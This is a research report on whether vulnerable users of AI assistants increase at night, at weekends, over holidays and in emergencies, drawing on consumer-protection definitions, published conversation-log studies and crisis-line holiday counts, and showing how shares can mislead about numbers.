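# Seasonal and situational spikes in vulnerable users, and how AI assistants should adapt

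## What makes a user vulnerable, and how timing can matter

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about code and recipes, and also about debts, symptoms, break-ups and grief. A vulnerable user is someone who is more likely than usual to be harmed by a poor answer because of their health, a life event, low resilience or limited capability. A spike is a temporary rise in the number, share or severity of vulnerable users' conversations, for example late at night, over Christmas or in the week after a flood. Many people assume that spikes happen, but fewer say whether they expect the number, share or severity to rise, and the answer affects what an assistant should do.

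### Vulnerability as a state

This report borrows its definition of a vulnerable user from consumer protection. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially likely to be harmed, particularly when a firm takes too little care. It lists four drivers of this risk. The first is health conditions that affect everyday tasks, including mental illness and addiction. The second is life events such as bereavement, job loss, the end of a relationship and new caring duties. The third is low resilience, which means little ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock. The fourth is low capability, which includes limited knowledge of money and poor literacy, English or digital skills.

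The FCA wrote for banks, lenders and insurers, but the drivers carry over to a chat window without much strain:

- Health: a man who takes insulin asks for a two-day fasting plan and does not mention the insulin.
- Life events: a woman whose husband died last week asks whether to accept a quick cash offer for the house.
- Resilience: a courier with no savings asks whether a high-interest loan is a sensible way to repair his van.
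- Capability: a tenant who reads little English pastes in a letter from her landlord, and cannot tell that the assistant has misread the deadline.

Thousands of other people could ask the same questions and not be harmed by a mediocre answer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) base their notion of "user welfare safety" on this point, arguing that the same advice poses different risks to different people, so nobody can judge its safety from the text alone. To construct example users, they asked professionals to consider financial fragility, social support, health barriers and access to resources. That list overlaps heavily with the FCA's drivers, but it has no separate heading for life events, the driver most closely tied to dates.

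The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk along which everyone moves. People may be at greater risk briefly, as during a hospital stay, or for years, as in long-term unemployment. The FCA reviewed its guidance in *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, published in 2025, and left the text unchanged. The international standard on consumer vulnerability, ISO 22458, takes the same view. According to BSI, the British standards body, it defines vulnerability as a "state" in which personal, situational and market factors put someone at risk of harm while they deal with a service provider. BSI says this state can be permanent, temporary or sporadic.

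The drivers also differ in how quickly they change. Poor literacy or a chronic illness may last for decades, while a bereavement begins on a particular day. The drivers can also compound. The FCA gives the example of a bereavement or separation leading to mental ill-health or low resilience, with limited capability making matters worse. A date is therefore most likely to matter when it brings a sudden change to someone whose long-term circumstances already leave them less able to cope.

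Two of the FCA's cautions are especially relevant to software that talks to strangers: not everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability is vulnerable, and people may not want the label. The regulator therefore advises firms to avoid the word "vulnerable" when talking to customers and to focus on the possible harm. A widow who asks for a soufflé recipe on the anniversary of her husband's death may just want the recipe. Data protection law also limits what a company may infer about her state of mind.

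### Five kinds of timing

Of the cycles that may affect vulnerability, the time of day and the day of the week repeat most often. *The Mind After Midnight*, a paper on wakefulness at night, hypothesises that sleep loss and the body clock together alter mood, the response to reward and judgement in people who are awake when they would normally be asleep. If so, the same person is more vulnerable at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon. The paper also lists reasons people are awake at night, including insomnia, nightmares, alcohol and stress, so a sample of night-time users would contain more troubled people even if the night itself had no effect. The day of the week probably matters more because it affects whether other people are available to help. Doctors' surgeries and advice offices close on Sundays, and the FCA counts poor access to help among the characteristics that raise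 risk.

Public holidays extend those closures and add expectations about family and good cheer. They can also bring relief, since work stops and relatives visit, so we need data to know whether they make people more or less vulnerable overall. Popular accounts tend to assume an answer. Partnership on AI's *Are AI Companions the Cure for Your Holiday Blues?*, a blog post from a non-profit that works on AI policy, says the winter holidays are often the loneliest time of year for some people and cites a survey of what Americans expected to feel. Such a survey doesn't measure how lonely people felt on the day, and it is even less direct evidence of how often they talked to a chatbot.

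Some difficult dates are specific to one person, such as the day a parent died, the date of an assault, or a wedding anniversary after a divorce. When distress worsens around such a date, psychologists call it an anniversary reaction. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* explains why researchers find these reactions useful. Bereaved people may differ from others in genes or upbringing, which complicates any comparison between the two groups. Those traits do not change as the anniversary approaches, so a change in risk around the date points towards the bereavement itself. According to Make the Connection, a website for US military veterans, the weeks and even months around the date can also be hard.

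Anniversaries of deaths are spread across the year, so even if every bereaved user had a bad week around one, the number of users struggling on any given day would stay almost flat. The exception is an event that killed or injured many people at once, because the people it affected share an anniversary. News outlets often replay the footage on that date.

Shared emergencies, unlike holidays, mostly come without warning. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, cites the Covid-19 pandemic and extreme weather as outside causes of temporary vulnerability. The FCA observed that many more people were at greater risk of harm during the pandemic. An emergency can involve all four drivers at once, because people may fall ill, lose their jobs, use up their savings and have to fill in unfamiliar forms. Many of them would show little emotion in a chat. For example, someone whose kitchen has flooded may ask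 only how to word an insurance claim.

The AI provider controls the last kind of timing. A company can retire a model that people have grown attached to, change its manner, tighten the limit on messages or suffer an outage. The FCA describes a parallel in lending, where a borrower falls ill, the lender offers no suitable mortgage relief, and the borrower's stress and debts grow. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, treats distress when the AI is unavailable as one mark of dependence on it. For a user who depends on an assistant in this way, a routine product change can be a life event. Of the five kinds of timing, this is the only one the company schedules, so it can warn users or delay the change.

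### Number, share and severity

In December 2025, BMJ Group, which publishes the medical journal *The BMJ*, issued a press release on chatbots and loneliness. The release included advice that clinicians ask patients about problematic chatbot use, particularly in holiday periods "when vulnerable populations are most at risk". It is unclear from the release whether more vulnerable people turn to chatbots during the holidays, whether they make up a larger share of chatbot traffic, or whether the same people are worse off.

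The number is a count of vulnerable people who write or, more often in practice, of their conversations. Conversations can increase while the number of people stays the same. If 20,000 people who usually hold 1.5 conversations a day hold two each on a holiday, their conversations rise from 30,000 to 40,000. The share is the number of vulnerable people's conversations divided by all conversations. Severity is how great the need is in each one. Sharma and colleagues grade it in four steps. At "none" the user is stable and has adequate support, and at "mild" there is some stress but the person is coping. "Moderate" means acute distress, a major disruption of life or impaired decision-making, and "severe" means an extreme state such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to safety.

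A provider would respond differently to each kind of increase. If the number of vulnerable users rises, any human reviewers and the services the assistant refers people to will have more work. If users' vulnerability becomes more severe, a bad answer can do more harm. If only the share of vulnerable users rises, the provider may not need to do anything, since this can happen when fewer other people use the assistant.

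That last possibility is the composition effect, which can be shown with invented figures. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 chats on an ordinary day, of which 30,000, or 3.0%, are emotional. On a public holiday, offices and schools close, and all other use falls by 30%, from 970,000 chats to 679,000. Emotional use stays at 30,000 chats, which is now about 4.2% of the 709,000 total. A newspaper could truthfully report that the share of emotional conversations had risen by two-fifths, although their number had not changed. With other use at its normal level, it would have taken nearly 13,000 extra emotional chats to produce the same share.

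In general, if the ordinary share is *s* and other use falls by a fraction *d* while emotional use holds steady, the new share is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)). When *s* is small this comes to roughly *s* / (1 − *d*), so a fall of 30% in everything else inflates the share by a little over 40% whatever vulnerable people do. Share and number can even move in opposite directions:

| Day | Other chats | Emotional chats | Emotional share |
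|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 970,000 | 30,000 | 3.0% |
| Holiday: other use down 30%, emotional use unchanged | 679,000 | 30,000 | 4.2% |
| Holiday: other use down 30%, emotional use down 10% | 679,000 | 27,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency: other use up 40%, emotional use up 20% | 1,358,000 | 36,000 | 2.6% |

On the second holiday, fewer people bring their troubles, but their share of all chats rises because total use falls even more. In the emergency, there are 6,000 additional emotional chats, but the share doesn't reflect this increase because so many other people are looking for practical information. Anyone who looks only at the share, in the last column, would be alarmed by the holiday and miss the emergency.

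The same arithmetic can distort measures of average severity. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 emotional chats, or one in ten, are severe. If 6,000 of the milder conversations take place with family and friends instead during a holiday, one in eight of the remaining chats is severe. Average severity has risen, even though there are still 3,000 severe chats and no one has got worse.

To estimate how many conversations involve vulnerable users on a given day, multiply their share by that day's total. Sharma and colleagues do this for severe vulnerability, multiplying the share in their sample by an assumed 100 million conversations a day. This is reasonable for a typical day, but a holiday estimate needs the holiday's total, so outsiders can't make one if a company publishes only percentages.

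Even a real rise in the number of distressed conversations could have more than one cause. Sharma and colleagues discuss how user feedback about Claude changed over time, but they could not tell whether users had more trouble in their lives, whether they had become more willing to disclose it, or whether different users were sending feedback. They note that as models make fewer basic errors, complaints about errors may decline, leaving personal conversations over-represented in the feedback. This is the same composition effect, but it happens over months and does not depend on a holiday.

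### What each kind of evidence can measure

Conversation records provide the most direct evidence because researchers can see what people ask an assistant and when. Researchers can easily calculate the share of conversations that show signs of vulnerability, but they need the day's total to calculate the number, and they can judge severity only from the text. Emotional language is an imperfect guide to vulnerability, as the insurance claim for the flooded kitchen illustrates. Sharma and colleagues add that they used imperfect automatic classifiers, studied only one company's product, and examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow how a person was doing from one conversation to the next.

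A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service where trained people respond to others in distress. Its logs count contacts by hour and date, but only from people who chose to seek human help. When the lines are full, the number of answered calls reflects staffing as much as need.

Death and hospital records cover whole populations and include exact dates, but they capture only the most severe outcomes. Researchers usually express the result as a relative risk, which is the rate of an event on one kind of day divided by its rate on ordinary days. A relative risk of 1.33 means the rate is a third higher. *Investigating risk of self-harm and suicide on anniversaries after bereavement by suicide*, a Danish study, lists several limits of such data. It could include only self-harm that received medical treatment, it had no measure of grief or of closeness to the dead person, and it had little statistical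 power to detect a modest effect because the events are rare.

Before-and-after studies compare the periods before and after a sudden event. They suit emergencies and product changes, which have a clear starting date, but they mislead when something else changed in the same week or a trend was already under way.

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn things that no log contains, such as why someone turned to a chatbot and how they felt afterwards, but the answers depend on memory and candour. Kempermann and colleagues, who asked people which personal details they would give an assistant, warn that people's stated preferences may differ from what they do when they type a question. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different kinds of use, so they can test whether the assistant caused a change in them.

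Detection tests measure how well a classifier or an assistant identifies people whose condition the researchers already know from another source. In simulated conversations, a language model plays a user with a set history and state, and researchers measure how an assistant behaves towards that user. These simulations cannot show how many such users exist or on which days they write. Kempermann and colleagues used three invented profiles for each level of vulnerability within a topic, and they caution that the profiles do not represent the population. Company rules and laws set out what an assistant ought to do, but only tests or conversation records can show whether it does.

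## Conversation records: when people bring personal troubles to assistants

The companies that run AI assistants have the most direct record of when people bring personal troubles to an assistant, because every conversation is timestamped. Since 2025, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures from their logs, and two academic teams have collected chat histories from volunteers. Personal matters make up a larger share of the traffic at night and at weekends, but whether more people are in trouble at those times is much less clear. The published figures do not cover the days between Christmas and New Year.

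### How a log study works

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of about 144,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's assistant Copilot, or 37.5 million in all, from 7 January to 25 September 2025. The sample excludes anyone signed in through a business or educational account. Because it was about the same size every day, it doesn't show how busy each day was. If twice as many people as usual wrote about loneliness one Sunday, and twice as many about everything else, the sample would look the same as usual.

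Software then removes identifying details. In a later study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a program deletes names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, and a language model writes a short English summary of what the user wanted. Researchers analyze only the summaries and do not read the original conversations. This protects users, but a summary can lose the tone of a message even when it keeps the subject.

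Next, a language model labels each conversation. In the 2025 Copilot study, the model gave every conversation one of 30 topics, such as "Relationships" or "Money", and one of 11 intents, such as "Searching" or "Advice". A woman's question about whether to leave her husband would probably be labeled "Relationships" and "Advice". A widower's question about how to pay for a funeral might be labeled "Money", which would not show that he is bereaved.

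The labels are imperfect, and researchers check them against human judgement where they can. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, sorted conversations into 40 topics and found that the machine's choice was right in 70% of a sample of 50. In its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), Anthropic reports 84.3% agreement between people and its own model on types of emotional conversation. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their machine ratings fell within one step of the human rating. This is a loose standard, since their severity scale has only four steps and a "mild" case rated "moderate" would pass.

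### Valentine's Day and the small hours

Of the studies reviewed here, only the 2025 Copilot study links a named holiday to personal conversations. In February 2025, "Personal Growth and Wellness", the topic that includes mental health and self-help, rose before Valentine's Day, and "Relationships" peaked on the day.

Both findings are about ranks. Costa-Gomes and colleagues ranked the topics in each period from 1 (most common) to 30 (least common), but did not publish the number or share of conversations behind each rank. This makes it hard to tell from a change in rank how much a topic grew. If five topics each account for between 2.0% and 2.2% of conversations, a topic that grows from 1.9% to 2.3% will pass all five, while the leading topic could grow from 15% to 20% and stay at rank 1. The Valentine's peak could therefore reflect a large or small rise in conversations about relationships.

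The Valentine's Day rise could also reflect happy people. The topic covers family, dating and love, so a man who wants a good line for a card counts the same as one whose partner has just left. The data include only one Valentine's Day, which fell on a Friday. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), a Microsoft blog post about the findings, went further than the paper, describing a "spike in activity" and calling the Valentine's spike "annual". The data cannot establish either claim because they show only topic ranks and cover one February.

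The night-time result has similar limits. "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the ranking overnight until dawn. In June it entered the top ten on phones, and "Personal Growth and Wellness" entered the top ten on desktop computers, but neither did so in July. Costa-Gomes and colleagues interpret the night-time pattern as people turning to large questions when nobody else is awake. That may be right, but a topic also rises when the topics above it shrink, and questions about work and education drop after office hours. Some people asking about religion at dawn may also be preparing to pray.

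Ranks can also hide changes, because a topic can stay in first place while its share rises and falls a great deal. This could be true of "Health and Fitness", which was the top topic on phones at every hour of the day and in every month. The team took that ranking as a sign that the phone serves as a constant confidant.

Comparing seasons is even harder because the users changed during the year. Programming was much more common in January than in September, while society, culture and history became more common topics. The team suggests that people with less technical interests joined and that existing users began using the assistant for a wider range of things. A comparison between a winter month and a summer month would include this drift along with any seasonal effect. The sample also starts after New Year and ends before Thanksgiving, so it includes none of the winter holidays that popular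 claims about loneliness focus on.

### Health questions in the evening

Microsoft's health study covered more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 that the labelling software had classed as health and fitness. About 22% came from the United States and about 45% were in English. A second classifier sorted them by purpose, labelling 40.7% as general health information, 10.9% as questions about symptoms, 8.0% as questions about an existing condition and 3.9% as emotional wellbeing.

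That 3.9% is a share of health conversations, not of everything people ask Copilot, and it covers a broad category. Only 12.2% of it was people asking for support with a current emotional difficulty, or about one health conversation in 210. Larger shares wanted to understand an emotional or behavioural problem of their own (30.5%) or asked for routines to manage stress (13.4%). However, the researchers warn that the general category probably hides personal worries, because the classifier puts doubtful cases there. Someone who asks about the side effects of a diabetes drug, for example, may be curious or may have just started taking it.

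Emotional wellbeing, symptoms and existing conditions each made up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. Costa-Gomes and colleagues offer several explanations: negative mood builds through the day and peaks in the evening, according to earlier research; people may have more time to reflect then; and doctors are harder to reach.

Some of the rise must come from the composition effect, in which a share grows because other use has fallen. Academic research and medical paperwork together make up 21.4% of Copilot's health conversations, and both shrink after working hours. If they halved at night and nothing else changed, emotional wellbeing would go from 3.9% of health conversations to about 4.4%, a relative rise of 12%. The researchers describe the actual increase in personal questions as marked, so the composition effect may not account for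 all of it. They do not give the hourly totals needed to work out how much it explains.

The person typing is not always the person in difficulty. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned a dependant, such as a child or an elderly parent. Among conversations about emotional wellbeing, about 15% concerned a dependant or someone else, and the classifier could not determine whom a further 13% concerned. This complicates any count of vulnerable users, because both the user and the person they are asking about may be vulnerable. For example, a mother who asks about her baby's fever at two in the morning has to judge the answer while short of sleep.

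The study covers a single January and cautions that New Year's resolutions may have increased the number of fitness questions. That would lower the emotional share, so 3.9% might be a little low for an ordinary month.

### Weekends, term time and tax day

For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations with its assistant Claude every day, instead of seven days at a time as it had before. This made daily and hourly patterns visible. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The shares of conversations about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice also rose at weekends, while the shares for business letters, marketing copy and slides fell.

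The company published only shares, so the same objection applies to the weekend result as to the evening one. If the number of personal conversations stayed the same, a fall of about 45% in work and coursework would account for the whole change. A fall that large is quite plausible for office work on a Saturday.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) documents a rise in personal use whose cause is partly known. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break. If only the amount of coursework had changed, personal use would have reached about 38%, so the students' absence could explain at most three points of the seven-point rise. Anthropic also mentions an influx of casual users from around February.

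A fall in other use is unlikely to explain very large spikes in a topic's share. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax return deadline, the share of tax questions was eight times its May average, and it dropped sharply on 16 April. If the number of tax questions had not risen, all other use would have had to fall by almost nine-tenths, so people clearly did ask more about tax. The spike also shows that daily sampling can pick out a single date when the effect is large enough.

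Requests for sleep advice, as a share of all requests, peaked at around five in the morning relative to their daily average. Many people writing at that hour presumably cannot sleep. There are also likely to be few other requests then, which could raise the share even if the number of requests for sleep advice did not increase.

### Night use among people with depressive symptoms

Company logs record what people typed but don't independently measure how they were doing. For the academic study *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada in spring 2026. Each donated a ChatGPT history and completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depressive symptoms over the last two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms, though it is not a diagnosis. The 195 people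 who scored 10 or more accounted for 46,490 of the 187,093 conversations.

The higher-scoring group did not use ChatGPT more. Their median was 101 conversations each, against 106 in the other group. They used it differently:

| Measure (average per person) | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between 23:00 and 04:59 | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
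| Conversations about an interpersonal problem | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations with sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The night-time gap remained after the team adjusted for differences such as age, gender and volume of use. It also held, at 14.5% against 9.4%, when they looked only at the two weeks before the survey, the period the PHQ-8 asks about. That check matters because a history may go back years, and a person who is depressed now may have been well for most of it. The mental-health gap held too, at 6.7% against 3.2%. Over the full histories, the higher-scoring group also used more words such as "I" and more absolute terms, but in the last two weeks those differences could have been chance.

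The time of a conversation is weak evidence about any one user. People who scored 10 or more still held 86% of their conversations outside night-time hours. They made up 25% of participants, and if all participants had held the same number of conversations, they would have accounted for about 33% of those at night, with the rest coming from people who scored lower.

The study also cannot establish why the gap exists. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring duties, shift work and differences in routine as possible reasons. The gap may exist only because people who are already unwell stay up later.

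The team also found what it calls recurring month-level patterns. Among people active for at least six months, those with higher scores had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their conversations. Their troubles came back or persisted. The term does not refer to a seasonal cycle, and the published results do not identify the calendar months.

ChatGPT's replies differed less between the two groups than the users' messages did. Among conversations about health or mental health, 34.6% of the higher-scoring group's involved a high level of personal disclosure, compared with 26.1% of the others', and 19.8% sought emotional support, compared with 12.5%. Yet ChatGPT recommended consulting a professional at almost the same rate for both groups, 16.9% and 16.0%. The team did not count suggestions to contact a crisis line or someone the user knows.

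ChatGPT did not necessarily ignore distress in the other 83% of cases. Seven in ten of the conversations in this comparison were about physical or general health, and many such questions don't require a doctor. ChatGPT also had no access to users' PHQ-8 scores. Sehgal and colleagues argue that a user who keeps disclosing and seeking support may seem ordinary in any single exchange and stand out only across their whole history. The near-equal rates are consistent with this argument.

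The team trained several models to identify the higher-scoring group from the histories. The best model, which used categories of words in the users' own messages, reached an AUROC of 0.591. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. At the model's standard setting, about a third of the people it flagged had scored 10 or more (precision 0.341), and it found just under half of all those who had (recall 0.487).

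At those rates, the model flagged about 279 of the 766 participants, of whom about 95 were true cases and 184 were not. It missed another 100 true cases. The model was right about 34% of the people it flagged, which is better than the 25% expected from flagging people at random, but the team judged it far too weak for screening. For most participants, the model had months or years of text, much more than an assistant has when it sees a single message.

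The sample has its own biases because participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and had to use ChatGPT at least weekly and be willing to share their history. A language model assigned the topic and loneliness labels, which the team describes as exploratory and unvalidated.

### How common serious distress is

These patterns concern how use is distributed. To plan for a spike, a provider also needs to know how common serious distress usually is, and three companies have published relevant estimates.

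OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025, alongside changes to the model's replies. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

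Estimates from Claude and Copilot count different things:

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | Published October 2025 | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | Published October 2025 | 0.07% |
| ChatGPT: heightened emotional attachment | Users active in a week | Published October 2025 | 0.15% |
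| Claude: severe vulnerability | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | About 0.3% |
| Claude: affective conversations | Conversations | 6–18 April 2025 | 2.9% |
| Claude: requests for personal guidance | Conversations, one per user | March–April 2026 | About 6% |
| ChatGPT: mental health | Conversations donated by 300 people | January 2023 – October 2025 | 5.7% |
| Copilot: emotional wellbeing | Health conversations | January 2026 | 3.9% |

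The 2.9% comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The company searched about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought counselling, coaching, companionship, romantic roleplay or relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic excluded requests for medical information, some of which mattered a great deal to the people asking.

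A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of people asked what they should do in their own lives. This definition is wider because it includes questions about careers, money and the law, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use had doubled. The wider definition may be more useful for studying vulnerability. Anthropic found people asking about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit-card debt, and some said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Those people fit the FCA's drivers of vulnerability, and many would never appear in a count of emotional conversations.

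Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring vulnerability itself. About one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they analysed showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the first filter let through only about 90% of the relevant conversations. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often risked distorting the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. This supports the idea that vulnerable people face a greater risk from the same assistant, although the study cannot prove that vulnerability was the cause.

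OpenAI compares counting rare conditions to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. These false positives could also make a spike look smaller than it is. Suppose 0.05% of users are in crisis, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The published figure will be 0.15%, three times too high. If the number in crisis then doubles over a holiday while total use stays the same, the published figure will rise to only 0.20%, so the doubling will look like an increase of a third.

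A weekly figure also makes one-day spikes hard to see. If the people showing signs of suicidal planning were spread evenly over seven days and their number doubled on one of them, OpenAI's figure would rise from 0.15% to about 0.17%. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a difference of that size between two announcements would be very weak evidence of a spike.

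### The missing weeks in December

None of the studies reviewed here reports how people used an assistant on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day or New Year's Eve. Sharma and colleagues came closest, with an eight-day sample that ended on 19 December 2025, but they combined the eight days into one estimate. Microsoft's health study begins in January 2026 and gives no results for individual dates. Anthropic compared November with February. Its study of affective conversations ended two days before Easter Sunday.

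The donated histories include Christmas periods. Karnam and colleagues analysed conversations from a period that included Christmas 2023 and 2024, and most people in the depression study had used ChatGPT for over a year. Neither team published results by calendar date, which would have been difficult with such small samples. The 300 people in the study by Karnam and colleagues had an average of about 130 conversations a day in total, of which seven or eight concerned mental health, so one would expect about 15 mental health conversations over two Christmas Days. A doubling to 30 would probably be noticeable, but an increase of a third, to 20, could easily be chance.

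They would also have to separate the holiday's effect from a longer trend. Mental health took up a 19% larger share of conversations under GPT-4o, released in May 2024, than under the older GPT-3.5. Christmas 2024 could therefore look worse than Christmas 2023 just because people had begun using ChatGPT for more personal things.

Weekend figures cannot fill the gap, because on a holiday the personal share of conversations can rise while the number of troubled ones falls.

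Companies could answer the question with data they already collect. Microsoft used a sample of 144,000 conversations a day. In a sample that size, a 2.9% share would be roughly 4,200 affective conversations, enough to detect a change of a few per cent in that share. The company would also have to publish the day's total. Anthropic was sampling Claude conversations daily by April 2026, and if it has continued, it will be able to do this for Christmas 2026.

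## Crisis-line records: holidays, weekdays and hours

Crisis lines, unlike AI companies, have released counts of how many people sought help on Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. In the most careful count, contacts fell below usual levels on the holidays and rose above them straight afterwards, a pattern called a post-holiday rebound in this report. That count covers only one organisation and one winter. Other lines publicise a Christmas surge, usually without enough detail to check it. Much larger data sets cover weekdays and hours but not holidays.

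### The fall and the rebound

The Trevor Project runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people in the United States. Its research brief *Holiday Crisis Trends* covers the 2018 holiday season. For each holiday, staff divided the number of incoming contacts over a two-day period by the average for the same weekdays in the previous four weeks, then did the same for the next two days. Christmas Eve fell on a Monday in 2018, so they compared it and Christmas Day with the Mondays and Tuesdays of the previous four weeks.

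This design deals with two common problems. Demand for crisis lines varies by day of the week, so comparing a holiday with an average day could make a normally quiet weekday look like a holiday effect. Many lines are also growing, and a four-week window leaves little time for growth to distort the result.

| Holiday in 2018 | The two holiday days | The next two days | All four days |
|---|---|---|---|
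| Thanksgiving and the Friday after | 30% below normal | About 20% above | About 5% below |
| Christmas Eve and Christmas Day | 40% below normal | About 20% above | About 10% below |
| New Year's Eve and New Year's Day | 20% below normal | About 20% above | About normal |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the four days as equally busy in a normal week. By this calculation, the line lost 0.8 of a normal day's contacts over Christmas and gained 0.4 afterwards, so at most half of the missing contacts turned up within two days.

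The New Year figures probably understate both the fall and the rebound. The four Mondays before New Year's Eve included Christmas Eve, and the four Tuesdays before New Year's Day included Christmas Day. If those two days were 40% below normal, they lowered each baseline by 10%, and a fall of 20% from that baseline is a fall of about 28% from normal. The unusually busy days after Christmas likewise raised the baseline for 2 and 3 January. The Trevor Project mentions no correction for either effect.

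The brief offers two explanations for the pattern. Young people may be unable to reach out while surrounded by family, so they wait a day or two, or some may enjoy the company and feel lonely once it ends. If the first explanation is right, young people may be at least as distressed as usual on Christmas Day without the counts showing it. If the second is right, need is lower that day. The brief relies on earlier research that LGBTQ youth have less family support and face more rejection than their peers, which makes the first explanation plausible for this group, but the brief's counts fit either one.

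If lack of privacy keeps people away, phone calls should fall more than written messages, because relatives can overhear a call. The published figures combine all contacts, so testing this would require a breakdown by type.

Staff at two general crisis lines have described something similar among callers of all ages. John Reusser, the founding director of Idaho's suicide prevention hotline, told the local broadcaster KIVI in *Finding Hope* that the line gets slightly fewer calls around the holidays and more right after them, as people return to work and the bills arrive. The marketing coordinator of an Iowa line told Radio Iowa that its call volume falls over the holiday season, and attributed this to visits, cards and neighbours bringing cookies. Both accounts are impressions from people who know their line well, but they can't establish the size of the fall.

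### What crisis lines claim about Christmas

Crisis Text Line (2019), a US text-message crisis service, by contrast described an uptick around the holiday season, "almost like clockwork". The two accounts may be compatible, since contacts could rise over the whole season and still fall on Christmas Day. The season can last six weeks and include end-of-term exams, which the service lists among its texters' worries.

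Contacts to the Australian crisis line Lifeline usually peak at 5 to 6% above average between Christmas and New Year's Eve, and again on the day after the New Year's Day holiday, according to a media release (Lifeline, 2022). This timing fits a rebound, although the rise is much smaller than the Trevor Project's.

A year later, a Lifeline spokesperson forecast a rise of about 20% to the news site PEDESTRIAN.TV. The spokesperson expected calls to rise by about 7%, from an average of 3,000 a day to 3,200, along with up to 600 or 700 texts a day. For calls and texts together to rise by 20%, texts would have to roughly triple from a usual 170 to 250 a day. The spokesperson may instead have compared calls alone with calls and texts combined. The article's headline claim that someone would call every 22 seconds works out at about 3,900 a day, which matches 3,200 calls plus 700 texts.

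In New Zealand, Lifeline Aotearoa's *Lifeline inundated with crisis calls over the Xmas period* reported calls 16% above "usual volumes" from 24 December 2015 to 4 January 2016. At one call every five minutes, that is about 40 extra calls a day. The release does not define the usual volume, and it also appeals for government funding. The count could easily show a rise even if Christmas Day was quiet, because it includes the days when any rebound would occur. The line's clinical manager suggested that people may be more distressed over the holidays and also have fewer other services to turn to. Having fewer services available would increase calls even if nobody felt worse.

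Samaritans, which runs a helpline across the UK and Ireland, publicises its Christmas Day total most years. Whether that total is high or low depends on the comparison:

| Christmas Day | Calls for help that day | Total for a longer period | Average day in that period | Christmas Day against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, UK and Ireland (forecast) | About 10,000 | 5.7 million a year | 15,600 | 36% below |
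| 2019, UK and Ireland | Over 10,000 | Over 250,000 from 1 December to 1 January | 7,800 | 28% above |
| 2023, Ireland | Almost 900 | Nearly 30,000 in December | 970 | 7% below |
| 2024, Ireland | Over 800 | Over 30,000 in December | 970 | 17% below |

The first row comes from Samaritans' *Mental health, family, isolation and loneliness expected to be top concerns* and the second from Samaritans' *The importance of being there to listen at Christmas* (2020). At 5.7 million a year, the charity would have handled about half a million calls over the 32 days in the second row, twice what it reported. The two totals almost certainly count different things, so neither comparison is reliable. Samaritans' *Impact Report 2024/25* (2025) gives a yearly total of 3.3 million, or about 9,000 a day, which would make a day with 10,000 calls slightly busier than average.

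The Irish figures, from Her.ie (2024) and Connolly's *Do not struggle in silence* (2025), are a little better because both parts of each comparison come from the same December. They suggest a slightly quiet Christmas Day, although Connolly's article opens with Samaritans volunteers in West Cork preparing for a surge. The rounding is coarse, and all of these are counts of calls answered, which depend on how many volunteers worked over Christmas.

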